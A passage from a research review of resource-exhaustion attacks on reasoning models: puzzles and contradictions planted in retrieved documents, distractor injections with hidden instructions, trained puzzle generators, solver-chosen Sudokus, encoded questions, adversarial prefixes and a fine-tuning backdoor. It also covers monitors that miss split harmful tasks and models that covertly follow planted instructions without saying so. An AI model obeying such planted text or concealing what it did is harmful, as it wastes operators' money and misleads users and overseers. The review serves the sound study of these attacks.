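A monitor that reads the whole conversation has more evidence to use. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts, including 582 tasks that were split into several requests, typically seven. Monitors that judged the agent's actions ranked a harmful transcript above a harmless one 95% of the time.

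That figure doesn't show whether a monitor flags an attack at the right moment. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects the victims' passwords and emails them to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would be too early, and one at message 71 would come after the harm was done. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as timely only if it fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. By that standard, every monitor did poorly on split tasks. A deliberation trigger faces the same difficulty, because it would have to start the slow mode when the parts together begin to reveal the harmful goal.

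Attackers can make split tasks harder to recognize by mixing in unrelated harmless requests, as earlier work cited by Pramod and colleagues found. An attacker can also spread the parts over several accounts or over models from different companies, as Kothamasu and colleagues point out, so that no single monitor receives the whole task.

### Tests that vary ethical cues

Most of these experiments measure whether a model refuses or how harmful its answer is, not the quality of its moral judgment. A model can refuse the bank letter because it contains the word "dementia", without considering the mother's interests, and would then also refuse a daughter honestly asking how to apply for guardianship. A model can also weigh the situation well and write a letter, if the facts justify one.

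A few studies change morally relevant or irrelevant features directly. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) removed the word "morally" from prompts that asked 14 models to complete a judgment about a scenario. The models' internal scores separated the two classes of scenario almost as well without the word, with a median probability of ranking a pair correctly of 0.89, compared with 0.90 with it. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the models don't need an explicit label to make a moral distinction. But removing the word changed only the question and left the facts of the scenario the same, whereas rewording the letter changes how the facts appear.

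Other features of a situation do shift models' moral judgments. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varied the emotional weight of a situation, the closeness of the people involved and the emphasis on consequences, and nearly all of its 22 models changed their preferences. Some of these changes may be justified, because closeness can be morally relevant. The changes in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) are harder to defend, because the added material had no bearing on the decision. Negative material made models less likely to choose the option that helped others, and positive material made them more likely to. An attacker might therefore be able to influence a model's moral judgment, as well as the choice between fast and slow reasoning, without changing any relevant fact.

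The ability that a trigger for longer reasoning needs is closest to what *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. The paper criticizes existing tests for using carefully edited scenarios, which don't show whether a model can find those features in ordinary, cluttered text. Its method adds irrelevant detail and checks whether the response keeps the same meaning.

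That method could be adapted to test the switch. An experimenter would take requests like the bank letter, reword or remove one cue at a time while leaving enough evidence for a careful reader to recognize the harm, and record whether the model reasons at length. The experimenter would then force the slow mode on the same requests to test whether longer reasoning detects the harm in those that hadn't triggered it.

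## Experiments that hide needless work in the material a model reads

An attacker can put needless work in a web page, email or file that a model will read for someone else. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OVERTHINK* by planting puzzles in documents. In the February 2026 version of their study, the puzzles made all nine models reason longer, usually with little effect on the answer.

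### How OverThink works

An application such as a chatbot with web search takes a user's question, fetches a page and gives both to a reasoning model. The attacker can edit the page but not the question. They can also send their own requests to the model, or to a similar one, and count the reasoning tokens. The target is the operator, who pays for the extra reasoning while the user still gets the right answer. The attack works only on questions that make the system consult outside material, such as a request to summarize what people think of a company's shares, but not a request for a story about unicorns.

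Let *q* be the user's question, *z* the original page and *z*′ the altered one, and let *R* be the number of reasoning tokens the model generates. Kumar and colleagues set three conditions for a successful attack:

- The reasoning becomes much longer, so that *R*(*q*, *z*′) is far greater than *R*(*q*, *z*).
- The answer stays about the same and contains no trace of the planted text.
- Software that scans for planted instructions treats the altered page like the original.

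The attacker looks for the page that produces the longest reasoning on average while meeting the other two conditions. The usual search for a trigger string doesn't work well here because it needs a specific output to aim for. Breaking of Thought could aim for an empty reasoning block, but there is no single target text for long reasoning. Trying instead to keep the model from ever ending its reply tends to produce long, incoherent answers that a user would notice. Kumar and colleagues therefore started from puzzles that already take a lot of reasoning.

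### Why a Sudoku costs more than an olympiad problem

The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens three models used on different kinds of problem. The puzzles that took the most reasoning are not the ones people find hardest. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of choices with uncertain results, and the problems here require many small calculations from lists of states and rewards.

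| Problem | o1 | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20,588 | 25,561 | 17,092 | 21,080 |
| Markov decision process | 13,331 | 14,400 | 17,067 | 14,932 |
| ARC (abstract pattern puzzles) | 14,170 | 9,978 | 9,452 | 11,200 |
| 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad | 6,259 | 7,916 | 12,595 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench | 1,645 | 800 | 3,646 | 2,030 |

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how easily a model can check its own steps. In a Sudoku, it can check each digit against clear rules, find a conflict and try another digit. In an olympiad problem, it often can't tell whether a step is right, so it has less reason to go back. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate ease of checking from other differences between the problems, and the gap is much smaller for DeepSeek-R1 than for the two OpenAI models. In any case, a provider that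 estimated the cost of a task from how hard people find it would badly underestimate the cost of a Sudoku.

To make a puzzle trigger longer reasoning, the attacker gives a language model a few of the versions that have triggered the longest reasoning so far and asks for new ones. Because the length of the reasoning varies from run to run, the attacker tries each new version several times and keeps the best.

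The planted text must also give the model a reason to solve the puzzle. The model tended to ignore text that simply told it to solve something and keep the result out of the answer. Kumar and colleagues had more success with text that gave a pretext, such as a teacher preparing homework, and asked the model to let the result change the answer very slightly, for example by one word. One model treated a version of the text as suspicious and answered the user's question without doing the puzzle. Another version asked for so many methods of calculation that the model assumed they would agree and skipped most of the work.

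A puzzle without a good pretext was easy to notice. It increased o1's reasoning by a factor of 6.6, but only two of five answers were correct, and the answers often discussed the puzzle.

### How much reasoning the puzzles added

An attacker can write a generic text that works on any page, or one that fits the topic of a particular page and is harder to spot. On five questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions paired with Wikipedia articles, o1 averaged 751 reasoning tokens without an attack. The generic text raised this to 7,313 and the fitted text to 1,711. After the search for puzzles that use more reasoning tokens, the generic text raised the average to 13,555 (18 times the normal amount) and the fitted text to 5,850 (7.8 times).

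Some of the multiples printed in *OVERTHINK* for DeepSeek-R1 don't match the token counts beside them. The fitted text raised the average from 711 to 1,868 tokens, an increase of 2.6 times, but the printed multiple is 4.8. After the search, the average reached 6,980 tokens, which is 9.8 times the original, but the printed multiple is 5.9. All these averages are rough because they come from only five questions. Even without an attack, the standard deviation was 410 tokens for o1 and 635 for DeepSeek-R1.

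The test on nine models is more reliable. It used 100 questions each from FreshQA and SQuAD, which asks about short Wikipedia passages, and 150 from MuSR, which asks for deductions from long stories. Searching for puzzles that use more reasoning tokens would have been too expensive for a test this large, so it used the generic text without the search. The table shows average reasoning tokens before and after the attack, with multiples calculated from those counts. *OVERTHINK* appears to swap the pre-attack figures for o4-mini on SQuAD and FreshQA, because its printed multiples fit only the other way round, so the table switches them back.

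| Model | SQuAD | FreshQA | MuSR murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 1,300 → 7,710 (6×) |
| o3-mini | 140 → 4,900 (35×) | 560 → 2,180 (4×) | 650 → 4,920 (8×) |
| o4-mini | 100 → 3,310 (33×) | 390 → 3,680 (9×) | 390 → 3,710 (10×) |
| GPT-5 | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 1,030 → 5,770 (6×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 220 → 4,450 (20×) | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 380 → 710 (2×) |
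| Gemini 2.5 | 160 → 6,120 (38×) | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 1,180 → 5,680 (5×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 670 → 1,810 (3×) |
| Grok | 430 → 11,730 (27×) | 960 → 10,590 (11×) | 970 → 10,900 (11×) |
| Mistral | 260 → 3,490 (13×) | 1,050 → 3,600 (3×) | 800 → 3,980 (5×) |

The largest multiples come from SQuAD because its questions normally need so little reasoning. The attack added a similar number of tokens to o1's reasoning on every set of questions, about 6,400 to 7,300, so the number of added tokens describes the attack better than the multiple does. DeepSeek-R1 is an exception because its reasoning grew by only a few hundred tokens on the MuSR stories, where it seems to have mostly ignored the puzzle.

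The planted text is about 330 tokens long. On SQuAD, each of those tokens therefore caused o1 to generate about 22 more.

Accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points, averaged over all 45 combinations of model and task, and nearly all the answers still addressed the user's question. Kumar and colleagues also tried three detectors of harmful or planted instructions. None of them flagged the text, because a Sudoku is harmless in itself.

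### Other models, lower effort and a live chatbot

An attacker who can't test a puzzle on the target may be able to develop it on another model. A text tuned on DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, increased o1's reasoning 11.4 times. One tuned on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12 times, slightly more than a text tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Texts tuned on o1-mini increased o1's reasoning only 2.9 times. These tests again used five questions.

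Lowering the reasoning effort reduced the cost but did not prevent the attack:

| Effort setting for o1 | Normal | Under attack | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 345 | 4,940 | 14.3 |
| Medium | 751 | 7,313 | 9.7 |
| High | 806 | 10,176 | 12.6 |

Choosing low effort instead of high would cut the reasoning tokens an operator pays for under attack by about half. But o1 at low effort under attack still used six times as many as it did at high effort without an attack. The effort setting seems to affect how thoroughly the model works on a task more than which tasks it takes on.

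Kumar and colleagues also tried the attack on ChatGPT. They uploaded a document about Mars landings and asked who was the first person to land there. ChatGPT reasoned for 11 seconds with the clean document and 93 seconds with the puzzle added. Both times it correctly answered that nobody has landed on Mars. This was a single example, and server load can also affect response times, but the displayed summary of the reasoning shows ChatGPT working through the puzzle. The attack also left a small trace in the answer, which ended with the odd remark "in a fun twist, true".

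Pictures can also make a model do needless work, though the effect was smaller. To answer a question about a cat, GPT-5 used 704 reasoning tokens when given an ordinary photograph and 1,408 when the picture also contained enough facts and labels to fill a poster.

*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes attacks that plant text in the surroundings of robots controlled by models that process both images and language. Text that seemed to demand reasoning reliably slowed these models down, but arbitrary text did not. The most effective texts combined a numerical problem, an ethical conflict, an explicit request to reason and a rule about the format of the answer.

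The ethical conflict has the same purpose as the paragraph about a relative in danger above the pancake recipe.

### Contradictions instead of puzzles

The attack in *CODE* plants a self-contradictory passage on the same subject as the user's question, so it is less out of place than a Sudoku in an article about Mars. The passage gives three statements with different figures, each based on a slightly different way of counting. It says that two of the statements are true and one is false, but its evidence supports only one of them. No reading satisfies both the claim and the evidence, so the model keeps going back over the statements to reconcile them.

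One language model designs the contradiction and another turns it into a fluent passage. A third rewrites the passage in different styles, such as an archive record or an auditor's notes, and keeps the version that makes the target model reason longest. The contradiction accounts for most of the increase in reasoning length, and the style adds a smaller amount. Adding a fourth statement raised DeepSeek-V3.2's average from 7,446 tokens to 8,460.

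The experiment used 200 questions with numerical answers from each of two sets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The attacker added one passage per question to the document collection, and the retrieval system selected that passage every time.

| Model | HotpotQA, reasoning tokens | HotpotQA, accuracy | MuSiQue, reasoning tokens | MuSiQue, accuracy |
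|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 → 7,996 (20.9×) | 50% → 75% | 638 → 8,721 (13.7×) | 35% → 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 → 10,721 (6.9×) | 57% → 72% | 2,274 → 12,525 (5.5×) | 42% → 70% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 → 55,665 (24.7×) | 54% → 78% | 3,270 → 70,575 (21.6×) | 39% → 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 → 9,795 (10.4×) | 50% → 62% | 1,276 → 10,275 (8.1×) | 41% → 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 → 3,376 (7.5×) | 72% → 81% | 970 → 5,164 (5.3×) | 51% → 70% |

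The passage was designed to confuse, but the attack improved every model's accuracy, probably because one of the three figures in the passage is the correct answer. The results therefore don't show that a contradiction leaves accuracy intact when the attacker doesn't know the answer or leaves it out. The prompt in these tests also told the model to check the question against its own knowledge, which may have led it to reason longer about the conflict.

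*CODE* shows that planted text can get through a retrieval system and lengthen the model's reasoning without setting it a separate task, so a developer who removes off-topic material from retrieved pages would have less to remove. But the attacker has to anticipate each question and write a passage for it, whereas a generic OverThink text can go on any page.

Contradictory instructions can also stop a task altogether. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes an agent that writes and runs code to use a database. A planted tool description requires a step that breaks the connection the agent has just opened. The code fails, so the agent writes new code that follows the same description and fails again. It can repeat this indefinitely without running the user's query.

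### When needless work displaces the task

Needless work can also suppress reasoning when it takes the place of reasoning that the request needs. Zaremba and colleagues call one version of this "nerd sniping", in which a model gets caught up in unproductive reasoning. Their evidence is that attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning. They proposed nerd sniping as a possible attack but did not deliberately build one. Their automated attacker sometimes found a similar method on its own, giving the model instructions that used up its reasoning on something unrelated to the policy it was meant to follow.

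Zhang, Xu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) tested a deliberate attack of this kind in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, inserting a puzzle and a hidden instruction into prompts for six models. Unlike OverThink, the attack was designed to make the model fail at its original task. When a model was comparing two answers, for example, the planted text could include an instruction to give one a higher score. Accuracy fell by an average of 60% when the planted text came at the end of the prompt, 53% when it came in the middle and 49% when it came at the start.

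Those figures combine the effects of the puzzle and the hidden instruction. A control condition that used ordinary planted instructions without a puzzle can separate the two. The table compares the conditions on multiple-choice exam questions and on tasks that require calling software tools. The puzzle is a competition mathematics problem. Figures in brackets are average token counts, including the answer.

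| Model | Task | No attack | Instruction without puzzle | Instruction with puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Exam questions | 89% (941) | under 1% (542) | under 1% (4,928) |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam questions | 84% (1,790) | 2% (927) | 3% (3,090) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Exam questions | 99% (887) | 89% (708) | 88% (845) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Tool use | 50% (347) | 46% (533) | 22% (3,343) |
| Qwen3-8B | Tool use | 56% (402) | 55% (330) | 43% (1,654) |
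| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tool use | 55% (322) | 53% (364) | 53% (360) |

On the exam questions, the hidden instruction told DeepSeek-R1 to choose a particular wrong option, and the model nearly always did, with almost no difference whether or not the puzzle was included. Without the puzzle, its output was shorter than usual, so this failure to ignore planted instructions has little to do with long reasoning.

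The tool-use results show the opposite pattern. The instruction alone did little harm to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, while adding the puzzle did a lot. But the puzzle may have harmed them by giving them a different task. When the planted puzzle was a coding problem, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on tool use fell to 9%, and an automated judge found that 93% of its final answers had followed the planted instruction or worked on the planted problem.

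Zhang and colleagues also found that simple arithmetic could do as much harm as competition problems, so the harm does not depend much on the puzzle's difficulty.

In some cases, the length of the output may have caused the failure. On a test of following detailed instructions, a planted coding problem lowered the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 56% to 10%. With the instruction but no puzzle, accuracy was 53%. With the coding problem, the model's output averaged 28,718 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so many responses probably ran out of room before they reached the user's task.

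Users may not notice that a model has been distracted. A classifier labelled 75% of the cases where DeepSeek-R1 was distracted as "covert compliance", meaning that the model carried out the planted task in its reasoning but didn't mention it in its answer. The share for the other models ranged from 30% to 54%.

### Whether long reasoning causes the failure

Long reasoning often accompanies wrong answers even without an attack, partly because hard problems produce both. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that gpt-oss-20B wrote more on competition problems that people find harder and succeeded less often when it wrote more. The difficulty of the attacks could likewise explain the nerd-sniping pattern.

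Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, however. *Re²* (2026) compared 128 responses to each problem and found that longer responses to the same problem were less accurate. The paper attributes this to bad starts. For most of the wrong responses, a model that continued from the first 20% of the text was significantly less likely to succeed. On this account, the extra length comes mainly from a model trying to recover from an early mistake.

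A bad start can still make a model's answer worse because the text stays in what the model reads. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) measured the share of steps in a model's reasoning that belonged to failed attempts. Across ten models, this share predicted wrong answers better than length did. Accuracy also improved when the researchers edited failed attempts out of the reasoning, which is evidence that these attempts cause errors. An attacker who leads a model into many failed attempts at the user's own problem might therefore make the answer worse, while the same number of tokens spent on an unrelated Sudoku might not.

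The OverThink results support this distinction. Models were made to spend thousands of extra reasoning tokens on the same questions, but were not told to give wrong answers, and accuracy fell by only about 2 points on average. Many of the questions were easy, and a model that only has to find a fact on a page can still answer correctly after doing unrelated work.

The results on the murder mysteries, which require more inference, are more concerning. Accuracy fell for eight of the nine models, by 5.6 points on average across all nine. But each model answered only 50 of these questions, and the loss did not depend on how much longer the models reasoned. DeepSeek-R1 lost 6 points with about 330 extra tokens, while o1 lost 2 points with about 6,400. The planted text itself may have confused the models.

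Suppose the bank uses a model to check incoming letters for signs that a customer doesn't understand what she is signing. The son's letter is now the untrusted material, and he could hide a puzzle in it. If the model solves the puzzle and then returns to the letter, the extra reasoning alone probably won't stop it from noticing the mother's condition, although none of these experiments tested that kind of judgment. The son would do better to add an instruction to approve the letter, or enough work to make the model reach its output limit. If the model reaches the limit, the check returns no verdict, and the outcome depends on whether the bank's software treats a missing verdict as a warning or as permission to proceed.

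## Experiments with prompts built to make reasoning run long

Sponge examples, first described in 2021, are inputs that make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. According to *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), they slowed real translation services by a factor of up to 6,000. Other attacks targeted early-exit networks, which normally stop computing early on inputs that look easy. These attacks altered images so that the networks ran on to their later layers.

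Reasoning models are an easier target because the wording of a request largely determines how long they reason. In most of the experiments below, the attacker is a user who writes the whole prompt and wants the reply to cost as much as possible. The studies differ mainly in how the attacker finds such a prompt and how much computing power and access to the model the search requires.

### Training a model to write the prompts

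Liu and colleagues assume in their cost model that the attacker has a flat-fee subscription. Their attack for that situation, ReasoningBomb, is a small language model trained to write short puzzles in ordinary English.

The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to write a brief puzzle, solvable or not, that would keep another model thinking. They first fine-tuned it on 100 puzzles for each of three length limits (128, 256 and 512 tokens) to teach it to stay within the limit. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight puzzles per round and received a reward for each. This training made puzzles like the highest-reward ones more likely.

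Most of the reward came from their fast predictor of reasoning length, which used the internal state of an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. A puzzle that broke the length limit received no reward. Puzzles also received more if they differed from the other seven in the round. Without that incentive, the attack model wrote nearly the same puzzle every time, and a provider can save some computing on repeated prompts by reusing stored work. Another term in the reward penalized the attack model for drifting from its original style, which kept the puzzles readable.

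The predictor was only a rough guide. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the real lengths on the prompts it was trained on, but 0.56 on new prompts for the same model. It did equally well on Qwen3-32B, also with a correlation of 0.56, although the DeepSeek model was itself built from an earlier Qwen model. Given two new prompts, it picked the one with the longer response 71% of the time. These figures leave out prompts that reached the test's cap of 16,384 tokens, which are the ones an attacker wants most. Still, training only requires the predictor to identify the most promising puzzles in a group of eight.

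Liu and colleagues tested the puzzles on seven open models, two of which have no slow mode, and three commercial ones. With the 256-token limit, responses averaged 18,759 tokens. The averages ranged from 2,688 on Kimi-K2, which has no slow mode, to 30,924 on MiniMax-M2. GPT-5 averaged 6,783 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 24,701, but these two figures come from only 15 puzzles because the researchers were limiting the load on commercial services.

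The prompts reportedly produced responses six to seven times as long as those to benign queries. That figure is correct if the benign queries are an equal mixture of short factual questions and SimpleBench puzzles. Compared with responses to the AIME24 competition problems, they were only 1.6 times as long.

Without the training, Qwen3-8B given the same instruction wrote puzzles in its fast mode that led to an average of 13,904 tokens, about three quarters as many as the trained attacker's puzzles did. An attacker could therefore get most of the effect by asking a small free model for a tricky puzzle.

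### Breaking the logic of a problem

Suppose someone asks a model to adjust a pancake recipe for six people but doesn't say how many the original serves. The best reply is one sentence asking for the missing number. When information is missing like this, reasoning models often reason at length in circles instead, and Wang and colleagues automated the search for problems that cause this.

Their method is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection, recombination and random change. A language model first splits each of ten mathematics problems into its premises and its final question. In each of five generations, the algorithm then does the following:

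- It sends every problem to the target model and scores the response on its length and on the number of words that suggest hesitation.
- It keeps the highest-scoring problems and chooses others as parents, favouring those with higher scores.
- It swaps questions or single premises between parents, so that a question about trains may follow premises about apples.
- It occasionally deletes a premise or inserts one from another problem.

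The whole search needs about 60 queries to the target. The attacker has to see the response but not the model's internals.

The headline figure is an increase in response length of up to 26.1 times on MATH, a set of competition problems. It comes from DeepSeek-R1, whose longest response was 467 tokens on the intact problems and 12,206 on the altered ones. The model's average response length rose by a similar factor, 24.8. The averages for the other three models rose much less, by factors of 3.6 for Qwen3-Thinking, 3.9 for o3 and 4.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

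DeepSeek-R1's multiple is so high mainly because its baseline is low. It averaged 355 tokens on intact competition problems, hardly more than on school mathematics, while Qwen3-Thinking averaged 3,618. DeepSeek-R1's baseline also varied within the study. It averaged 202 tokens on intact problems from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, in the main results, but 685 in a second experiment on the same set. The attack's average of 3,589 tokens is 17.8 times the first baseline but only 5.2 times the second.

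The second experiment tested whether an attacker could avoid querying the target during the search. Wang and colleagues ran the search on Qwen3-14B, an open model, and sent the resulting problems to the four target models. On SVAMP, responses averaged 2.3 times their normal length on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.6 times on DeepSeek-R1, 7.1 times on o3 and 8.1 times on Qwen3-Thinking.

Counting hesitation words seems to help the search. When the score used length alone, the final problems produced responses averaging 6,258 tokens on MATH, compared with 18,315 when the score weighted length at 70% and hesitation at 30%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a search for length alone gets stuck on prompts that make a model wordy without confusing it. But the best weighting is uncertain, because problems developed on Qwen3-14B with equal weights produced shorter responses from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH than problems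 developed for length alone.

### Choosing hard puzzles with a solver

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SMTrap*, found prompts that make reasoning run long without querying a language model. They used a constraint solver, a conventional program that can solve a Sudoku by trying values and backing up whenever it reaches a contradiction. The solver reports how many contradictions it reached.

Language models solve such puzzles in a similar way, but in text. Yang and colleagues classified the steps in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reasoning and found that proposing values, checking them, reaching contradictions and revising made up 85% of its work on Sudokus and 96% on zebra puzzles, which give clues about who lives in which house. Three language models generally wrote more on puzzles where the solver hit more contradictions, although the trend was uneven.

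The attack starts with a solved puzzle and a set of clues. In each round, a program creates many variants by replacing one clue with another. It discards variants without exactly one solution, then keeps the remaining variant with the most contradictions if it has more than the current puzzle. The number of clues stays the same, so the prompt does not get longer. The search takes tens of seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

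Yang and colleagues tested the puzzles and three earlier attacks on seven commercial and open models from 2026. The earlier attacks were ReasoningBomb; AutoDoS, which uses a prompt of several thousand tokens to ask for a very long answer; and CatAttack, which adds irrelevant facts to a question. CatAttack was the weakest, with an average response of 13,392 tokens. The table shows the average response length in tokens for the other attacks.

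| Model | ReasoningBomb | AutoDoS | SMTrap, Sudoku | SMTrap, zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5,739 | 35,854 | 59,191 | 124,522 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,491 | 9,734 | 28,942 | 31,029 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14,388 | 20,915 | 32,392 | 28,663 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69,644 | 35,418 | 109,300 | 91,677 |
| GLM-5.1 | 31,354 | 38,682 | 115,334 | 80,271 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 34,944 | 25,590 | 77,041 | 85,593 |
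| Kimi-K2.6 | 26,315 | 28,825 | 75,354 | 92,776 |
| Average | 26,411 | 27,860 | 71,079 | 76,362 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on a Sudoku for an average of almost an hour. On the ChatGPT website, a zebra puzzle made GPT-5.4 reason for nearly 22 minutes.

The solver's guidance explains only part of the responses' length. Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 puzzles with fewer contradictions, and its responses still averaged 20,941 tokens for Sudokus and 23,125 for zebra puzzles. Searching for more contradictions raised both figures by about 30%. As with ReasoningBomb, most of the length came from the choice of task, and optimization added a modest amount. In the OverThink experiments, too, Sudokus took more reasoning tokens than any other kind of problem.

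The prompt on the website also had to tell the model to solve the puzzle by hand. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5 spent 144 seconds on a hard Sudoku instead of 315, because it could write a short program to find the answer. The instruction made little difference when developers called the model without tools.

### Hiding the question in an encoding

An attacker can also make an ordinary question slow to read. In *ExtendAttack*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced randomly chosen characters in a question with their standard numeric codes and added a note explaining how to decode them. They wrote each code in a randomly chosen number base, so the model could not convert them all the same way. The model has to do a small calculation for each replaced character before it can read the question. A short program can encode any text this way, with no search and no access to a model.

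The table shows the average length and accuracy of responses from o3 and Qwen3-32B. HumanEval and BigCodeBench are sets of programming problems.

| Problems | o3, plain | o3, encoded | Qwen3-32B, plain | Qwen3-32B, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 769 tokens, 98% | 2,153 tokens, 98% | 3,413 tokens, 98% | 5,535 tokens, 98% |
| BigCodeBench | 1,590 tokens, 63% | 3,355 tokens, 66% | 5,290 tokens, 65% | 7,739 tokens, 63% |
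| AIME 2024 | 8,571 tokens, 91% | 11,798 tokens, 87% | 13,051 tokens, 81% | 15,461 tokens, 78% |
| AIME 2025 | 9,992 tokens, 83% | 13,630 tokens, 88% | 16,164 tokens, 70% | 17,970 tokens, 64% |

The largest multiple for o3 is 2.8, on HumanEval, and on both sets of competition problems it is only 1.4. But the encoding added more than 3,000 tokens per competition problem and fewer than 1,400 per HumanEval problem, so a provider would lose more on the competition problems.

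Accuracy held up on the programming problems, so someone who checked only the answers would notice nothing wrong. The prompt is much easier to spot because bracketed numbers replace parts of its words.

Zhu and colleagues also added a generic OverThink puzzle to the same problems. On HumanEval, o3 mostly ignored the puzzle and used 951 tokens, whereas Qwen3-32B used 7,540 and its accuracy fell to 66%. OverThink reduced accuracy much less in its original experiments, which hid the puzzle in a document. An encoded question is harder to ignore than a planted puzzle because the model must decode it to get the user's request.

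### Making the model doubt itself

Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, put a 20-token string in front of an ordinary question. They searched for a string that would make the model begin its reply with a short phrase expressing doubt or a change of plan. Targeting only these opening words avoids having to control the thousands of tokens in a long reply, any of which could change from one run to the next.

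The search also has two other aims. One is to make the model still give weight to the opening phrase when it later writes words such as "wait" or "however". The other is to keep the model uncertain about each next token, since models normally become more certain as they approach an answer. The opening phrase seems to matter most. In a test on school mathematics with DeepSeek-R1-7B, a string optimized only for the phrase raised the average response from 424 tokens to 8,088. Optimizing for all three aims raised it to 13,346, the headline increase of 31.5 times.

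That version of the attack needs the model's weights. Miao and colleagues also tried a black-box version that builds a statistical model of which strings work and uses it to choose the next one to test. Output reached 7,847 tokens, 18.5 times the normal length. However, the attack's score still depends on the probability the target model assigns to particular words, which a user who sees only the response text cannot calculate.

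The other models were more resistant. The table shows average response lengths.

| Model | Problems | Normal | With the weights | Black-box version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | School mathematics | 424 | 13,346 (31.5×) | 7,847 (18.5×) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | MATH-500 | 1,271 | 9,578 (7.5×) | 6,661 (5.2×) |
| QwQ-32B | School mathematics | 991 | 3,298 (3.3×) | 3,150 (3.2×) |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 3,007 | 5,303 (1.8×) | 4,800 (1.6×) |
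| gpt-oss-20B | School mathematics | 253 | 1,980 (7.8×) | 1,183 (4.7×) |
| gpt-oss-20B | MATH-500 | 390 | 1,893 (4.9×) | 2,439 (6.3×) |

Strings developed on the open models had a smaller effect on commercial services. They made o3's responses about 2 to 3 times as long and those of the full DeepSeek-R1 24% to 42% longer. The black-box version had a larger effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It increased the average length 12-fold on school mathematics, from 240 tokens to 2,860, and about threefold on three much harder sets of tasks.

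The attack often ruins the answer. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy fell from 93% to 16%, mainly because many responses reached the limit of 16,384 tokens before giving a final answer. In one printed example, nonsense words precede a question about how much a babysitter earned, and the model uses up the whole limit trying to decode them as an unfamiliar cipher. In that case, at least, the failure involved confusion about the task, not just uncertainty about the reasoning.

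### A bound on the expected length

Miao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why their three aims should lengthen a response. The sound part of it is quite simple. Let *P* be the probability that the reply begins with the chosen phrase, which is *M* tokens long, and let *R* be the number of tokens left before the cap. Suppose that after the phrase, the chance of stopping at the next token is never more than *q*. The response then survives any given step with probability at least 1 − *q*, and survives *r* steps with probability at least (1 − *q*)^*r*. Adding up these probabilities gives

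expected length ≥ *P* × (*M* + (1 − (1 − *q*)^*R*) / *q*).

For example, suppose the phrase appears half the time, the chance of stopping at each token is at most 1 in 10,000, and about 16,000 tokens remain. Then the expected length is at least about 4,000 tokens.

The first aim of the search raises *P*. To connect the other two aims to *q*, Miao and colleagues assume that attention to the opening phrase lowers the chance of stopping by a predictable amount, and that their estimate of this effect is nearly right for every response the model might write. These assumptions already include much of what the argument is supposed to explain.

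The condition on *q* is also unrealistic. It has to hold at every point in every possible response, including after the model has given its final answer. A model will normally stop there with high probability, so *q* is close to 1 and the bound is almost uninformative. In the experiment with the 31.5-fold increase, 70% of the answers were correct, so most responses evidently did reach a final answer. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the attack than the theorem is.

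### Lengthening reasoning through training

*BadThink* installs a backdoor by altering only part of a model's fine-tuning data, between 10% and 40% in the experiments. Each altered example has an oddly formal instruction added to the question and a very long, fluent paragraph before the correct reasoning. Another language model writes many candidate paragraphs, scores them for relevance and fluency, and uses the best ones to write better candidates. After fine-tuning, including the instruction in a question made the reasoning more than 17 times as long on MATH-500. The extra text is padding the model has learned to produce, so the attack reveals little about what makes an untampered model reason for too long. Wang and colleagues describe a related attack called Deadlock, which makes the model repeatedly produce words such as "wait" or "but" at the end of a reasoning step, so that it almost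 never stops thinking.

### Why the multiples cannot be ranked

The table brings together the main result of each study.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Models behind the result | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBomb | An open model to train against | Average of ten | Factual questions and SimpleBench puzzles | 6–7× total tokens |
| Genetic algorithm | About 60 responses from the target | DeepSeek-R1 | Longest response to an intact problem | 26.1× longest response |
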